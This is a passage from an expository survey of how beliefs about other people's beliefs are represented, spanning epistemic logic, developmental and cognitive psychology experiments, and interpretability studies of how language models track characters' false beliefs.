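The left-hand side of this rule is in Ann's vocabulary, because the rule belongs to the context that receives the information. The right-hand side is in Bob's, and each item there is labelled with the context it comes from. The rule as a whole is therefore not in either agent's concepts alone. Whoever wrote it had to understand both words and judge that "unsafe" was a fair translation of "radon". Ann can benefit from the rule without having the concept of radon, since a program applies it by matching symbols.

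Ann gets a translation, which may lose information. If a second rule also turns Bob's `asbestos` into `unsafe`, she can't tell which of the two hazards he believes is there, so she can't predict whether he will recommend a fan or a specialist removal firm. If she instead kept Bob's own words in quotation marks, she could distinguish the two beliefs but would not understand either.

Bridge rules can also make the whole system inconsistent even when each context is consistent on its own. This would happen if Ann's view of Bob already contained `¬unsafe`, perhaps because he once offered to buy the house, and the rule then added `unsafe`.

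The design therefore moves the own-concepts problem from Ann to whoever writes the rules. A programmer who builds both agents can write good rules because the programmer has both vocabularies. Two people meeting for the first time have no such programmer, so one of them has to learn some of the other's concepts before either can write a rule. The structures of Heifetz and colleagues also depend on the modeller's vocabulary, because they include a richest space that can express everything. In both kinds of model, a concept the modeller lacks can appear only as a label.

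### A limit that a shared vocabulary does not remove

It would be natural to expect that if Ann and Bob had all the same concepts, a model could contain every belief that either might have about the other. The game theorist Adam Brandenburger and the logician H. Jerome Keisler proved that this is impossible if the language is expressive enough. Their proof grew out of a sentence:

*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

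*A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (2016) explains that an assumption is a person's strongest belief, so Bob's assumption is the belief that implies everything else he believes about Ann. If the sentence is true, a contradiction follows whether or not Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. If she does, then what she takes Bob to assume is correct, and she can see that it is, so she does not believe that his assumption is wrong. If she does not, then what she takes Bob to assume is incorrect, and she can see that too, so she does believe that his assumption is wrong.

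To turn this into a theorem, we need a model with a set of states for Ann and a set for Bob. In each of her states, Ann considers some of Bob's states possible, and the same holds for Bob. Ann *believes* a statement about Bob if it is true in all the states she considers possible. She *assumes* it if those are exactly the states in which it is true. The model is complete for a language if, for every statement about Bob in that language, Ann has a state in which she assumes it, and likewise for Bob's assumptions about Ann. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) presents the result that completeness leads to a contradiction if the language includes first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "every", "some" and "not", applied to who considers what possible. The proof runs as follows:

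1. Let D be the statement "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong." D is true in one of Ann's states if, in every state of Bob's that she considers possible there, Bob rules her state out. First-order logic can express this.
2. If the model is complete, Bob has at least one state in which he assumes D. "Bob assumes D" is also expressible, so Ann has a state in which she assumes that Bob assumes D. Call it x.
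3. Suppose D is true at x. In each state of Bob's that Ann considers possible at x, Bob considers possible exactly those of her states in which D is true, including x. So he does not rule x out, and D is false at x.
4. Suppose instead that D is false at x. Then Bob rules x out in every one of those states, and D is true at x.

So no model is complete for such a language. Either Bob has no state in which he assumes D, or Ann has no state in which she assumes that Bob assumes D.

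The problem resembles the one raised by Haas's sentence `b`, "George does not believe b", but here the circularity comes from two people's beliefs about each other, and no sentence has to refer to itself.

Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, shows that "Bob assumes D" may be true even though Ann cannot believe it if her beliefs are consistent. Yamada compares it with a sentence associated with G. E. Moore, "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining." Moore's sentence can also be true, but people cannot believe it if their beliefs are consistent and they believe that they have the beliefs they do. "Bob assumes D" is harder to believe than Moore's sentence because consistency alone rules out believing it.

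Ann has every concept she needs to understand the claim that Bob assumes D. She can wonder whether it is true, and a third person could believe it. She cannot believe it herself because it is partly about her own beliefs, so teaching her more concepts would not help. A modeller can avoid the contradiction by choosing a weaker language, but only one that cannot express both D and "Bob assumes D".

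## How people represent other people's beliefs

Psychologists, unlike modellers, have to find out what the people they study know and which concepts they have. Ann and Bob may disagree about whether a cellar is damp because they differ in knowledge, if only Bob has been down there, or in concepts, if they have different ideas of what counts as damp. Most experiments on beliefs about beliefs vary only what people know, so they test indirectly at best whether people can represent others' beliefs only in their own concepts.

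### How many levels people can follow

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1983). Their story, like Sally's, is about a false belief: a boy called Maxi is out when his mother moves his chocolate to another cupboard. None of the children aged three to four consistently pointed to the cupboard where Maxi would look, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

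Small changes to the task help younger children answer correctly. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* lists several, such as asking where the character will look *first*, or letting the child help to deceive the character. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that even fifteen-month-olds, judging by how long they looked at the scene, seemed to expect a person to search where she falsely believed an object to be. Other researchers have had mixed success replicating such results with infants. A three-year-old's wrong answer may therefore come partly from the demands of the task.

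Perner and Wimmer tested second-order beliefs in *"John Thinks That Mary Thinks That…"* (1985). In their story, John and Mary see an ice-cream van in the park, and the van later moves to the church. Each of them hears about the move separately, and neither knows that the other has heard. Children were asked where John thinks Mary has gone to buy an ice cream. The correct answer is the park, although both John and Mary know that the van is at the church. Children began to answer correctly at about six or seven, when the experimenters prompted them to think about John's belief. Researchers still use the story. In *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*, children heard the second-order question only if they had passed a memory question and a question about the facts, so that forgetting the story would not count as a failure to reason about beliefs.

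A wrong answer doesn't always show how far a child's reasoning got. *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* uses the earlier story of the chocolate moved from a drawer to a toy box, here by Ayla, who doesn't notice Murat watching. A child who says that Ayla thinks Murat will look in the toy box may be reporting Murat's belief or just the chocolate's location. Someone could separate the two mistakes by then moving the chocolate to a basket without Murat's knowledge. A child who considered only the facts would now answer "basket", and one who considered only Murat's belief would answer "toy box", while the correct answer would still be "drawer". The paper argues that five-year-olds usually go wrong by choosing a first-order strategy, which means they consider what one person believes but not what another person thinks that belief is.

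Adults can follow more levels of beliefs about beliefs. In *Theory-of-Mind Deficits and Causal Attributions* (1998), Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall read stories to students and asked them questions with up to five levels of mental states. The students did well up to the fourth level and made many more mistakes at the fifth. Cathleen O'Grady and colleagues found in *The Ease and Extent of Recursive Mindreading* (2015) that people could follow at least seven levels. Their participants did somewhat better when they watched actors play out the scenes than when they heard a description, which suggests that the students' mistakes in the earlier study came partly from the difficulty of understanding long sentences full of "thinks that".

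Neither result shows that people hold seven separate beliefs in mind. A question can mention four people's beliefs and still depend on a single event they all saw, as in the example of Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan. Like the story of Sally's marble, these stories test only whether people can keep track of who knows what, not how they would cope with characters whose concepts differed from their own.

### A language with and without "thinks"

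One explanation of the three-year-old's error is the theory theory, which holds that people understand each other through an intuitive theory of how perception, belief and desire lead to action. On this view, three-year-olds make this error because their theory does not yet allow for false beliefs.

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an intuitive theory of mind is a domain-specific programming language in the mind, meaning one suited to a single kind of job, as SQL is to searching databases. The paper's example is memo, a language that cognitive scientists use to model social reasoning, with statements such as `knows`, `thinks`, `wants` and `chooses`. In this proposal, the rules of the language are the theory, and thinking about a particular situation amounts to writing a program in that language.

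Consider a variant of the false-belief task in which a child opens a sweet box and finds a pencil inside. A friend is waiting outside the room, and the child has to predict what the friend will expect to find in the box. In simplified form, an adult's program would be:

```
box:     contents = pencil
friend:  thinks [ box: contents′ = sweets ]
friend:  chooses the guess that best matches contents′
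```

Here `contents` is what the adult believes is in the box, and `contents′` is what the adult thinks the friend believes is in it. The program predicts that the friend will guess sweets.

To model a three-year-old, Chandra and colleagues remove `thinks` from the language, along with the statement for updating beliefs, and call the result memo-junior. The nearest program that memo-junior allows is:

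```
box:     contents = pencil
friend:  knows contents
friend:  chooses the guess that best matches contents
```

The friend now has direct access to the child's record of what is in the box, so the program predicts, as three-year-olds do, that the friend will guess a pencil.

Memo-junior also fits some of what young children get right. In one experiment, an adult showed disgust at crackers and delight at raw broccoli. Children who preferred crackers still gave the adult broccoli. A memo-junior program can model this because `wants`, unlike `thinks`, does not require a second description of the world inside the first.

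The full memo language also excludes some programs that make no sense as accounts of people. Suppose Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know which bar he has chosen. If a programmer makes her go to whichever bar he is actually in, memo rejects the program because her choice depends on information she doesn't have. A similar program runs in a general-purpose probabilistic programming language, and its output is that the two will almost certainly meet.

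A `thinks` statement can contain another, to any depth. If the proposal is right, people who lose track at the fifth or eighth level have the theory they need but can't run such a large program in their heads.

The proposal changes what the false-belief task shows about concepts. The child and the friend have the same concepts of pencils and sweets, but the child's own theory has no way to express a false belief. The child, who is doing the representing, therefore lacks a concept needed to represent the friend's state of mind at all. Every memo-junior program is also a memo program, so an adult can model how a three-year-old sees other people, but not vice versa. The same asymmetry appeared in the formal models of unawareness, where Bob could work out what Ann's picture of him left out but Ann could not.

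Memo has no built-in concepts of bars, boxes or sweets, so they have to be supplied by the programmer, who uses the same concepts inside and outside `thinks`. To model a friend who sorts sweets differently, the programmer would first have to learn the friend's categories.

The proposal is worked out but not yet established by experiment. Chandra and colleagues present memo as one candidate among many, and they assume for the sake of argument that three-year-olds fail because they can't represent false beliefs. If children fail mainly because the task is demanding in other ways, memo-junior describes their answers but not their theory of mind.

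### Whether people store others' beliefs like their own

A program written in memo describes someone else's beliefs in the same language it uses for facts. In *The Social Sense* (2010), Ágnes Kovács, Ernő Téglás and Ansgar Endress argued that people similarly represent other people's beliefs in the same form as their own, and that both can guide action.

Bello (2011), in *Shared Representations of Belief and Their Effects on Action Selection*, describes their experiment. Adults watched scenes in which a ball rolled behind a screen while another character looked on. The ball then either stayed there or rolled away, and it sometimes moved again after the character had left. At the end the character came back, the screen dropped, and participants pressed a key as soon as they detected the ball. What the character believed made no difference to the task, but it seemed to affect how quickly people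 responded:

| Participant believes the ball is behind the screen | Character believes it is | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fast |
| Yes | No | Fast |
| No | Yes | Fast |
| No | No | Slow |

Surprisingly, as the third row shows, participants who had seen the ball leave were still quick to detect it if the character falsely believed it was there. When a pile of boxes replaced the character throughout, only the participants' own beliefs affected their speed. When the boxes appeared only at the end, in place of the returning character, the results were like those in the table, as if participants had kept track of the absent character's belief. Seven-month-old infants showed a similar pattern in how long they looked. Kovács and colleagues concluded that people work out others' beliefs automatically.

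Bello built a computer model to show how this could happen. When the model detects another agent, it creates a second "world" for that agent's perspective beside the one for its own. Rules then copy into the second world the events that both detected, but not those that only the model detected. ViewGen filled its viewpoints in much the same way, by copying its own beliefs unless something blocked them. The model's rules for action do not specify a world, so a rule to press the key if the ball is behind the screen can apply to the other agent's belief as well as to the model's own.

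The model took the most computing cycles when neither party believed the ball was there, the condition in which people were also slowest. Its cycle counts correlated with rough estimates of people's reaction times at 0.94 in the first experiment. In the experiment where boxes appeared at the end, the correlation was 0.69 and not statistically significant. With only four conditions in each experiment, even a high correlation is weak support. Bello found it unsettling that other people's false beliefs might affect what we do, but suggested that the arrangement could be useful in conversation, where speakers usually go on as if their listeners believe what they have just told them.

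The timing of an attention check is a simpler explanation of the reaction times. To show that they were paying attention, participants also had to press a key when the character left, which happened at different moments in different conditions. Jonathan Phillips and colleagues ran 13 experiments for *A Second Look at Automatic Theory of Mind* (2015). They found the same pattern as Kovács and colleagues, but traced the crucial differences to the timing of this check. Bello's model reproduces the pattern without testing what caused it, so it can't show that the original interpretation is right.

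The criticism shows only that these reaction times are no evidence that people store others' beliefs in the same form as their own, not that people store them in a different form. It also applies only to the adult results, since the infants did not press a key. If the original interpretation were right and people did use a single format, they might well build others' beliefs from the same concepts as their own. But the experiment varied only who had seen the ball move, so it cannot show what happens when two people's concepts differ.

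### The curse of knowledge

Bello describes his model as broadly simulation-theoretic. According to simulation theory, people work out what others think by imagining themselves in the other person's situation and reasoning as they normally would, much as programs do in simulative reasoning. On this account, to simulate someone who knows less than we do, we have to set aside what we know, and if we don't fully succeed, our knowledge will affect the result. Psychologists call this bias the curse of knowledge. The theory theory can also allow for it, since someone with a good theory may still apply it to the wrong information, so the bias is not enough to decide between the two accounts.

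In *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs* (2007), Susan Birch and Paul Bloom looked for the bias in adults. In their story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container, one of four, and leaves. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and then rearranges the containers so that the red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. Some knew the violin was in the red one, some knew it was in the purple one, and the rest knew only that Denise had moved it.

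Vicki has no reason to look anywhere but in the blue container, except that she might go to its old spot out of habit and find the red one there. Birch and Bloom expected that people who knew the violin was in the red container would use this possibility to justify overestimating the chance that she would look in the red one. As predicted, these participants put that chance at 34% on average, compared with 23% for those who didn't know where the violin was. They also gave a lower chance that she would look in the blue container, 59% compared with 71%.

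Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the study seven times with 3,074 people in total. The original had about 50 people in each group. The table shows the average estimate of how likely Vicki was to look first in the red container, in the original and in two of the repetitions.

| | Didn't know where the violin was | Knew it was in the red container | Knew it was in the purple container |
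|---|---|---|---|
| Birch and Bloom | 23% | 34% | 19% |
| Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, experiment 2 | 22% | 33% | 31% |
| Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, experiment 7 | 17% | 22% | 16% |

Experiment 7, the largest with 917 people, varied the order of the containers and found the bias at about half its original size. Experiment 2's result appears to match the original, but knowledge of where the violin was can't explain it. As the last column shows, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container also gave the red one a high rating. Another group, told only that Denise had rearranged the containers, gave the red one 29%.

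Across all seven experiments, knowing that the violin was in the red container raised people's ratings of that container by about a fifth of a standard deviation, less than half the original estimate. Ratings of the blue container, which most directly measure whether people allow for Vicki's false belief, did not fall reliably. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt calculated that a new study would need 394 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, and they doubt that the effect matters much in everyday life.

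The bias may be more important in children. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt cite earlier effects in three- and four-year-olds that were nearly three times as large as their own estimate for adults. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* examines how much of children's trouble with the classic false-belief tasks comes from an exaggerated curse of knowledge. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* reports that younger children were as likely as older ones to pass a version that did not require them to ignore their own knowledge. If this is right, young children may have something like memo's `thinks` but struggle to keep their own knowledge out of it.

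All of this concerns knowledge, since Vicki and the participants agree on what a violin is and which container is red. But people could also project their concepts onto others by assuming that everyone shares their understanding of a word.

### Different concepts behind the same word

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, measured how much people's concepts differ and how much people expect them to differ. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half of them about common animals and the other half about politicians. Each person answered 36 similarity questions about a single target, such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Everyone answered each question twice and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

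People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not guessing. But two people chosen at random agreed with each other only about half the time. Marti and colleagues then used a statistical method to group people with similar answers, adding another group only if it explained the answers enough better. They found between 5 and 13 versions of each animal concept and between 9 and 19 of each politician concept. They also estimated how many versions exist in the wider population, using a formula ecologists use to estimate how many species a sample has missed. The estimates went up to about 50. The chance that two random people shared a version was between 14% and 70% for the animals, and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

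Participants guessed on average that about two thirds of the others would agree with their answer, whether almost nobody did or as many as 80% did. Even those who gave the rarest answers mostly thought they were in the majority. The average guess rose only for questions on which nearly everyone agreed.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and the number of groups was similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful.

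It is less certain that these are differences in concepts. Two people who disagree about seals may have different concepts of a seal, or the same concept and different opinions of how seals move. They may also mean different things by "graceful", as Marti and colleagues acknowledge. People may also judge similarity on different grounds. Someone who compares animals by where they live will group a penguin with a whale, while someone who compares them by ancestry will group it with a finch, even if both know all the same facts about penguins. This is Davidson's difficulty about the child who says that whales are fish, and a larger sample would not remove it.

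People overestimated how many others would answer as they did, regardless of whether the answers came from concepts or from opinions. The study therefore bears both on concepts and on what people know about other people's concepts. Cassie made the same assumption when she used her own node for sweetness to record what Oscar believed about Lucy. However, the participants were guessing about strangers they had no evidence about. They might have done better after hearing someone explain that they group animals by habitat. The result shows that people project their own concepts by default, but not that they are unable to represent anyone else's.

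### What blind people understand about sight

People blind from birth provide a stricter test, because explanation cannot give them the experience of seeing. The British empiricists, including Locke, Berkeley and Hume, concluded from thought experiments that blind and sighted people must have very different concepts. Some early educational psychologists went further and called blind people's words for colour and light "verbalisms", meaning words with no real meaning for the speaker.

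Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe (2014), in *Thinking about seeing*, explain that if people understand others by re-creating their experiences, as simulation theory holds, blind people should have only a limited or unreliable grasp of sight. If people instead use an intuitive theory, they can draw on other evidence. A blind child hears people say "I see your toy on the top shelf", notices that they react to things far beyond their reach, and may come to understand seeing as a way of finding things out from a distance. Simulation theorists could reply that a person might build up an unfamiliar experience from familiar ones that are similar enough.

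Even young children learn a good deal this way. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman (1985) studied a blind four-year-old called Kelly. When they told her to look, she held out her hands. But when they asked her to stop her mother from seeing an object, she hid it in her pocket. She also understood that sighted people could perceive colours and that she could not.

In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) compared how 25 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults understood verbs. Each participant spent six to eight hours rating 2,041 pairs of verbs for similarity in meaning. For verbs of seeing and of giving off light, the two groups' ratings were indistinguishable, and the blind participants agreed with one another as much as the sighted ones did. Both groups distinguished a brief "peek" from a long "stare", and a steady "blaze" from a "flash".

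Earlier studies of colour had more varied results. Some blind adults judge the similarity of colours much as sighted people do, placing orange between red and yellow, while others make very different judgements of their own. People can therefore learn how colours are related without seeing them, but they learn this more reliably by sight.

Similarity ratings capture only part of what a word means to someone. A blind person might learn which words go together and still think about sight quite differently from a sighted person. Koster-Hale and colleagues looked for such a difference in brain activity by playing short stories to 13 sighted adults and 9 adults blind from birth. In some stories a character came to believe something by seeing, such as by recognising someone's handwriting, and in others by hearing, such as by recognising footsteps.

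The team focused on brain regions that are active when people think about others' thoughts. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases*, had already found that blind adults have the usual network of these regions. In the new analysis, the team tested whether the patterns of activity for stories about seeing were more similar to each other than to the patterns for stories about hearing. This was true in one region, the right temporo-parietal junction, to about the same extent in blind and sighted adults.

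This is evidence, though not strong evidence, that blind people distinguish beliefs based on sight from beliefs based on hearing, and do so in the same part of the brain as sighted people. Only eight blind participants had usable data for that region, and the result in each group only just passed the usual threshold for significance. In the left temporo-parietal junction, the two kinds of story produced distinct patterns only in the sighted group, although the difference between the groups was not significant. A brain region can also register that a belief came from sight without representing what the character saw.

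Blindness seems to affect how children learn about beliefs. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, tested children aged seven to ten on false-belief tasks. The 23 who were totally blind scored lower than the 60 with normal sight, and the 33 who were legally blind but had some vision scored in between. The size of the gap depended on the children's verbal ability, which makes sense if blind children learn about other minds largely through language.

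*Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* (Sak-Wernicka, 2015) found no difference between blind and sighted adults in first-order or higher-order reasoning about beliefs. In natural conversations, however, the two groups differed in which intentions, feelings and beliefs they recognised. Sak-Wernicka attributes this to blind listeners having less information, since they can't see the speaker's face. On this explanation, the groups differ in what they know about the people in the conversation, not in the concepts they have for describing them.

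In the most direct test, people judged what someone else could find out by looking. In *Contribution of first-person sensory experience to thinking about seeing*, Musz, Silverman and Bedny asked eighteen blind and eighteen sighted participants to rate how likely an observer was to know things such as another person's age, gender or eye colour. The observer was described as seeing or hearing the person, from nearby or far away, and briefly or for longer. The two groups agreed that hair colour is easier to make out than eye colour, and that an observer learns more from a longer or closer look. But the blind participants gave more weight to how long the observer looked, and the sighted participants to how far away the observer was. The blind participants' judgements about vision also varied more from person to person.

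These differences affect predictions about other people's beliefs. Suppose a witness watches a stranger for several minutes from the far end of a street. Based on the pattern in this study, a blind listener would tend to expect the witness to know more about the stranger's face than a sighted listener would expect. Both listeners have a concept of seeing and know that distance and time matter. Experience helps the sighted listener judge how much each matters, but a blind listener could correct the estimate, without ever having seen a face, by learning the distance at which people can no longer make one out.

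## How language models track who believes what

A language model has no explicit belief store, so nobody can point to a belief in it the way Cassie's designers could point to the node for Oscar's belief that Lucy is sweet. The model consists of billions of unlabeled numbers, which training has adjusted so that it predicts the next piece of text. To find out how it distinguishes Sally's belief from the facts, researchers have to examine what it computes as it processes her story.

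### Probes and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It updates these lists in a series of layers, where components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, and the activations at the last token determine what it outputs next.

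A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a language model's activations. They label many stories by whether a character believes a certain statement, then check whether the probe can predict the label of a new story from the activations alone. If it can, the activations contain information about the character's belief, but the model may never use this information.

To test whether a model uses a representation of a character's belief, researchers change some activations while the model is processing a story and see whether its answer changes. They often use patching, which means copying the replacement activations from a second story that differs in one respect. If the answer changes, this proves that the activations can affect it, but not that the researchers have described them correctly, because several descriptions may predict the same change.

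Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used both methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model. In one of their stories, a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained probes to predict whether it was true according to Noor and according to an all-knowing reader. Probes on many attention heads could predict the reader's view. For Noor's view, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on some heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

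The team then pushed the activations in the direction that the probes associated with "true for Noor, false for the reader". The model's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. In a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, the push mostly replaced one kind of error with another. The share of scenarios in which the model answered both versions correctly rose only from 37% to 38%.

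*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extended the probes to models that process video and again found that many attention heads encoded the character's belief. But neither study explains how a model computes what a character believes.

### Looking back through the story

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, proposed an answer for simple stories. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to the paper, Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers in four steps:

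1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup next to the mark for the drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their marks to the last token. Attention heads find the place in the story with matching marks, and retrieve the mark "second drink".
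4. It uses this mark to find the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. In one experiment, they used a second story in which Carla acts first and fills her cup with tea, so the correct answer is "tea", the first drink in the story. They copied the last token's activations from this story into the model's run on the original story. If the activations contained the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If they contained only the mark "first drink", it should answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The model answered "beer" when they patched any layer from 34 to 52, and "tea" when they patched layers after 56. It therefore seems to locate the answer before it retrieves the word.

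In a story where Bob can observe Carla's actions, a third lookback retrieves information about Carla, and the model answers that Bob also believes the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues are less sure exactly what information this lookback retrieves, because they can't tell from stories with only two characters.

Their main stories test ignorance more than false belief, since each character either knows what a container holds or doesn't know. But they also found the mechanism when using stories from BigToM, the collection that Noor's story comes from, which does include false beliefs.

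*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies how models separate a belief from a conflicting fact. The models read sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Patching revealed two mechanisms, a "slot" that holds a colour and a "router" that selects whether the model reports the colour Anna believes it is or the real one.

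When the researchers replaced the contents of the slot, answers about reality changed almost as much as answers about Anna's belief, so the slot does not mark its contents as a belief. When they replaced the router's activations, the model switched between Anna's colour and the real one, without importing a colour from the other story. They found this in versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 with about seven billion parameters. The models used the same slot when they had to infer Anna's belief from what she saw.

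Cassie's network has a similar division, with one node for "Lucy is sweet" and other parts that record who believes it. But Cassie keeps Oscar's belief in her network between questions, whereas Steele and colleagues conclude that the language model rereads the colour from the text each time. In this respect the model is more like ViewGen, which built viewpoints only when needed. Their evidence comes from a few sentence patterns, and most of their questions ask for a colour.

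*Mechanist* (2026) reports attention heads that answers about beliefs depend on, which it calls "belief heads", and traces how they form during the training of a small model, Pythia-1B. But a head that matters for questions about beliefs may matter just as much for other questions.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) tested this possibility by comparing beliefs with two other things that can go out of date.

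| Task | Out of date | Up to date | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves. The owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. | Alice sees the owner move the truck. | Where would Alice go to find the truck? |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before the owner moves it. | Someone photographs the truck after the owner moves it. | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
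| Python | `b = a.copy()`, then `a[1]` changes | `b = a`, then `a[1]` changes | What is `b[1]`? |

In Python, `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so a later change to `a` also appears in `b`, whereas `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list that the change doesn't affect. The Python task has no characters or plot, and nothing in it can see or think.

The researchers used three kinds of prompt pairs. In the first, the agent's belief was out of date in one prompt and up to date in the other, but the two locations were swapped so that the correct answer stayed the same. A head that carries only the answer has nothing new to pass between these prompts, while a head that signals that the belief is out of date should push the model towards the wrong location. In the second kind, the answers differed but both beliefs were out of date or both were up to date. In the third, the prompts differed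 in both ways.

For each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the team copied the head's output at the last token from one prompt to the other and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between the two answers. Each kind of pair gave a list of 1,920 effects, which they call a fingerprint.

Two groups of heads stood out. Those that signalled whether the belief was out of date were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that retrieved the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The two fingerprints were weakly correlated, at 0.21, but their sum had a correlation of 0.98 with the fingerprint for pairs that differed in both ways. Gemma-2-27B-it, a model from a different family, gave similar results.

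The team then correlated the fingerprints across tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the heads had the same pattern of effects in both tasks.

| Tasks compared | Out-of-date signal | Answer retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Belief and Python | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photograph and Python | 0.85 | 0.72 |

For the out-of-date signal, the belief task resembled the Python task more than it resembled the photograph task. This would be surprising if the heads were specialised for reasoning about minds.

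The same heads could still carry a different signal in each task, so the researchers also tested whether the signal from one task worked in the others. They took 22 heads that mattered for out-of-date beliefs and, for each task, calculated the difference in their average output between out-of-date and up-to-date prompts. They then added this difference, as a steering direction, to the heads' outputs in the other tasks. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own direction.

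| Source of the direction | Effect on belief prompts | Effect on photograph prompts | Effect on Python prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photograph | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Python | 75% | 23% | 100% |

A direction from photographs changed answers about Alice's belief slightly more than the direction from beliefs did. Shuffling the directions among the heads almost eliminated the effect. The tasks therefore share at least part of the signal, though the weaker transfer to and from Python suggests that part of it is also specific to each task.

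Sahin and colleagues propose that the out-of-date signal works by directing the later heads' attention. When they changed the signal just before the last layers, those heads shifted their attention between the old location and the new one, as predicted. The model's answers changed less. Adding the signal to true-belief stories reduced accuracy from 93% to 64%, but removing it from false-belief stories reduced accuracy only from 97% to 94%, about as much as a random change of equal size did. So redirecting attention is probably only part of how the model reaches its answer.

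### What a general check can and cannot do

In the stories, the out-of-date location always comes first, so a head that seems to signal "out of date" might just signal "choose the first location". Tests with Python programs addressed this by varying the positions separately. The heads' outputs followed the difference between `b = a.copy()` and `b = a` much more closely than any measure of position. Patching the heads still worked when the correct answers were in the same position in both programs.

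Another experiment with Python makes the signal harder to describe. A copied list can differ from the original in one element and match it in the rest. The heads' outputs reflected whether the list as a whole was out of date, even when the question was about an element that had not changed. A comparable signal for Alice would indicate that some part of her view of the world was out of date, but not that she was wrong about the truck.

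The results make it unlikely that the model is just remembering stories like Sally's, since the same heads work on Python lists. The model could still be following a very abstract template, because all three tasks have the same simple structure. Sahin and colleagues also intervened mainly at the last token, after the model had processed the whole prompt, so earlier steps could still be specific to beliefs. In those steps, the model presumably had to work out that Alice was out of sight when the truck moved, that photographs don't update, or that `a.copy()` makes a separate list. Each of these requires different knowledge. The lookback for who can observe whom may also be specific to observers.

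A general signal that a belief is out of date is also not enough when several people hold different outdated beliefs. If Alice last saw the truck on Elm Avenue and Bob last saw it on Oak Street, the model has to detect that these locations are out of date and also match each one to the right person. Sahin and colleagues tested only one belief at a time, and name testing several as future work.

A region of the human brain responds more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs, so the models may differ from us here. But a mechanism can represent beliefs without being reserved for them, as Cassie's nodes do.

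Models may also use the same mechanisms for tracking beliefs as for understanding language in context, such as recognising sarcasm. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested 48 open models on both and found a correlation of 0.68 between the scores. A model's score on mental-state tasks predicted its understanding of language in context better than its score on general language tests did. The team also looked for units inside the models that were more active for stories about mental states than for control stories, and they call their overall evidence for shared mechanisms suggestive.

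### Beliefs about beliefs

Many older tests of nested belief contain questions that a single shared event can settle, so You and colleagues built a new one, HopToM, in which a different event settles each level. In October 2026 they reported these results for models that had to answer directly:

| Model | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92% | 62% | 59% | 33% | 36% |
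| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70% | 33% | 43% | 16% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 35% | 41% | 17% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60% | 49% | 33% | 15% | 14% |

The small rise at the fifth order for two of the models may come from the test's design. The answer to a fifth-order question is usually one of the earliest locations in the story, so a model that names an early location may be right by luck. When models were wrong, they often used the evidence for a shorter chain of beliefs than the one in the question. People also found the questions difficult, but they could not reread the stories, so their scores are not directly comparable to the models'.

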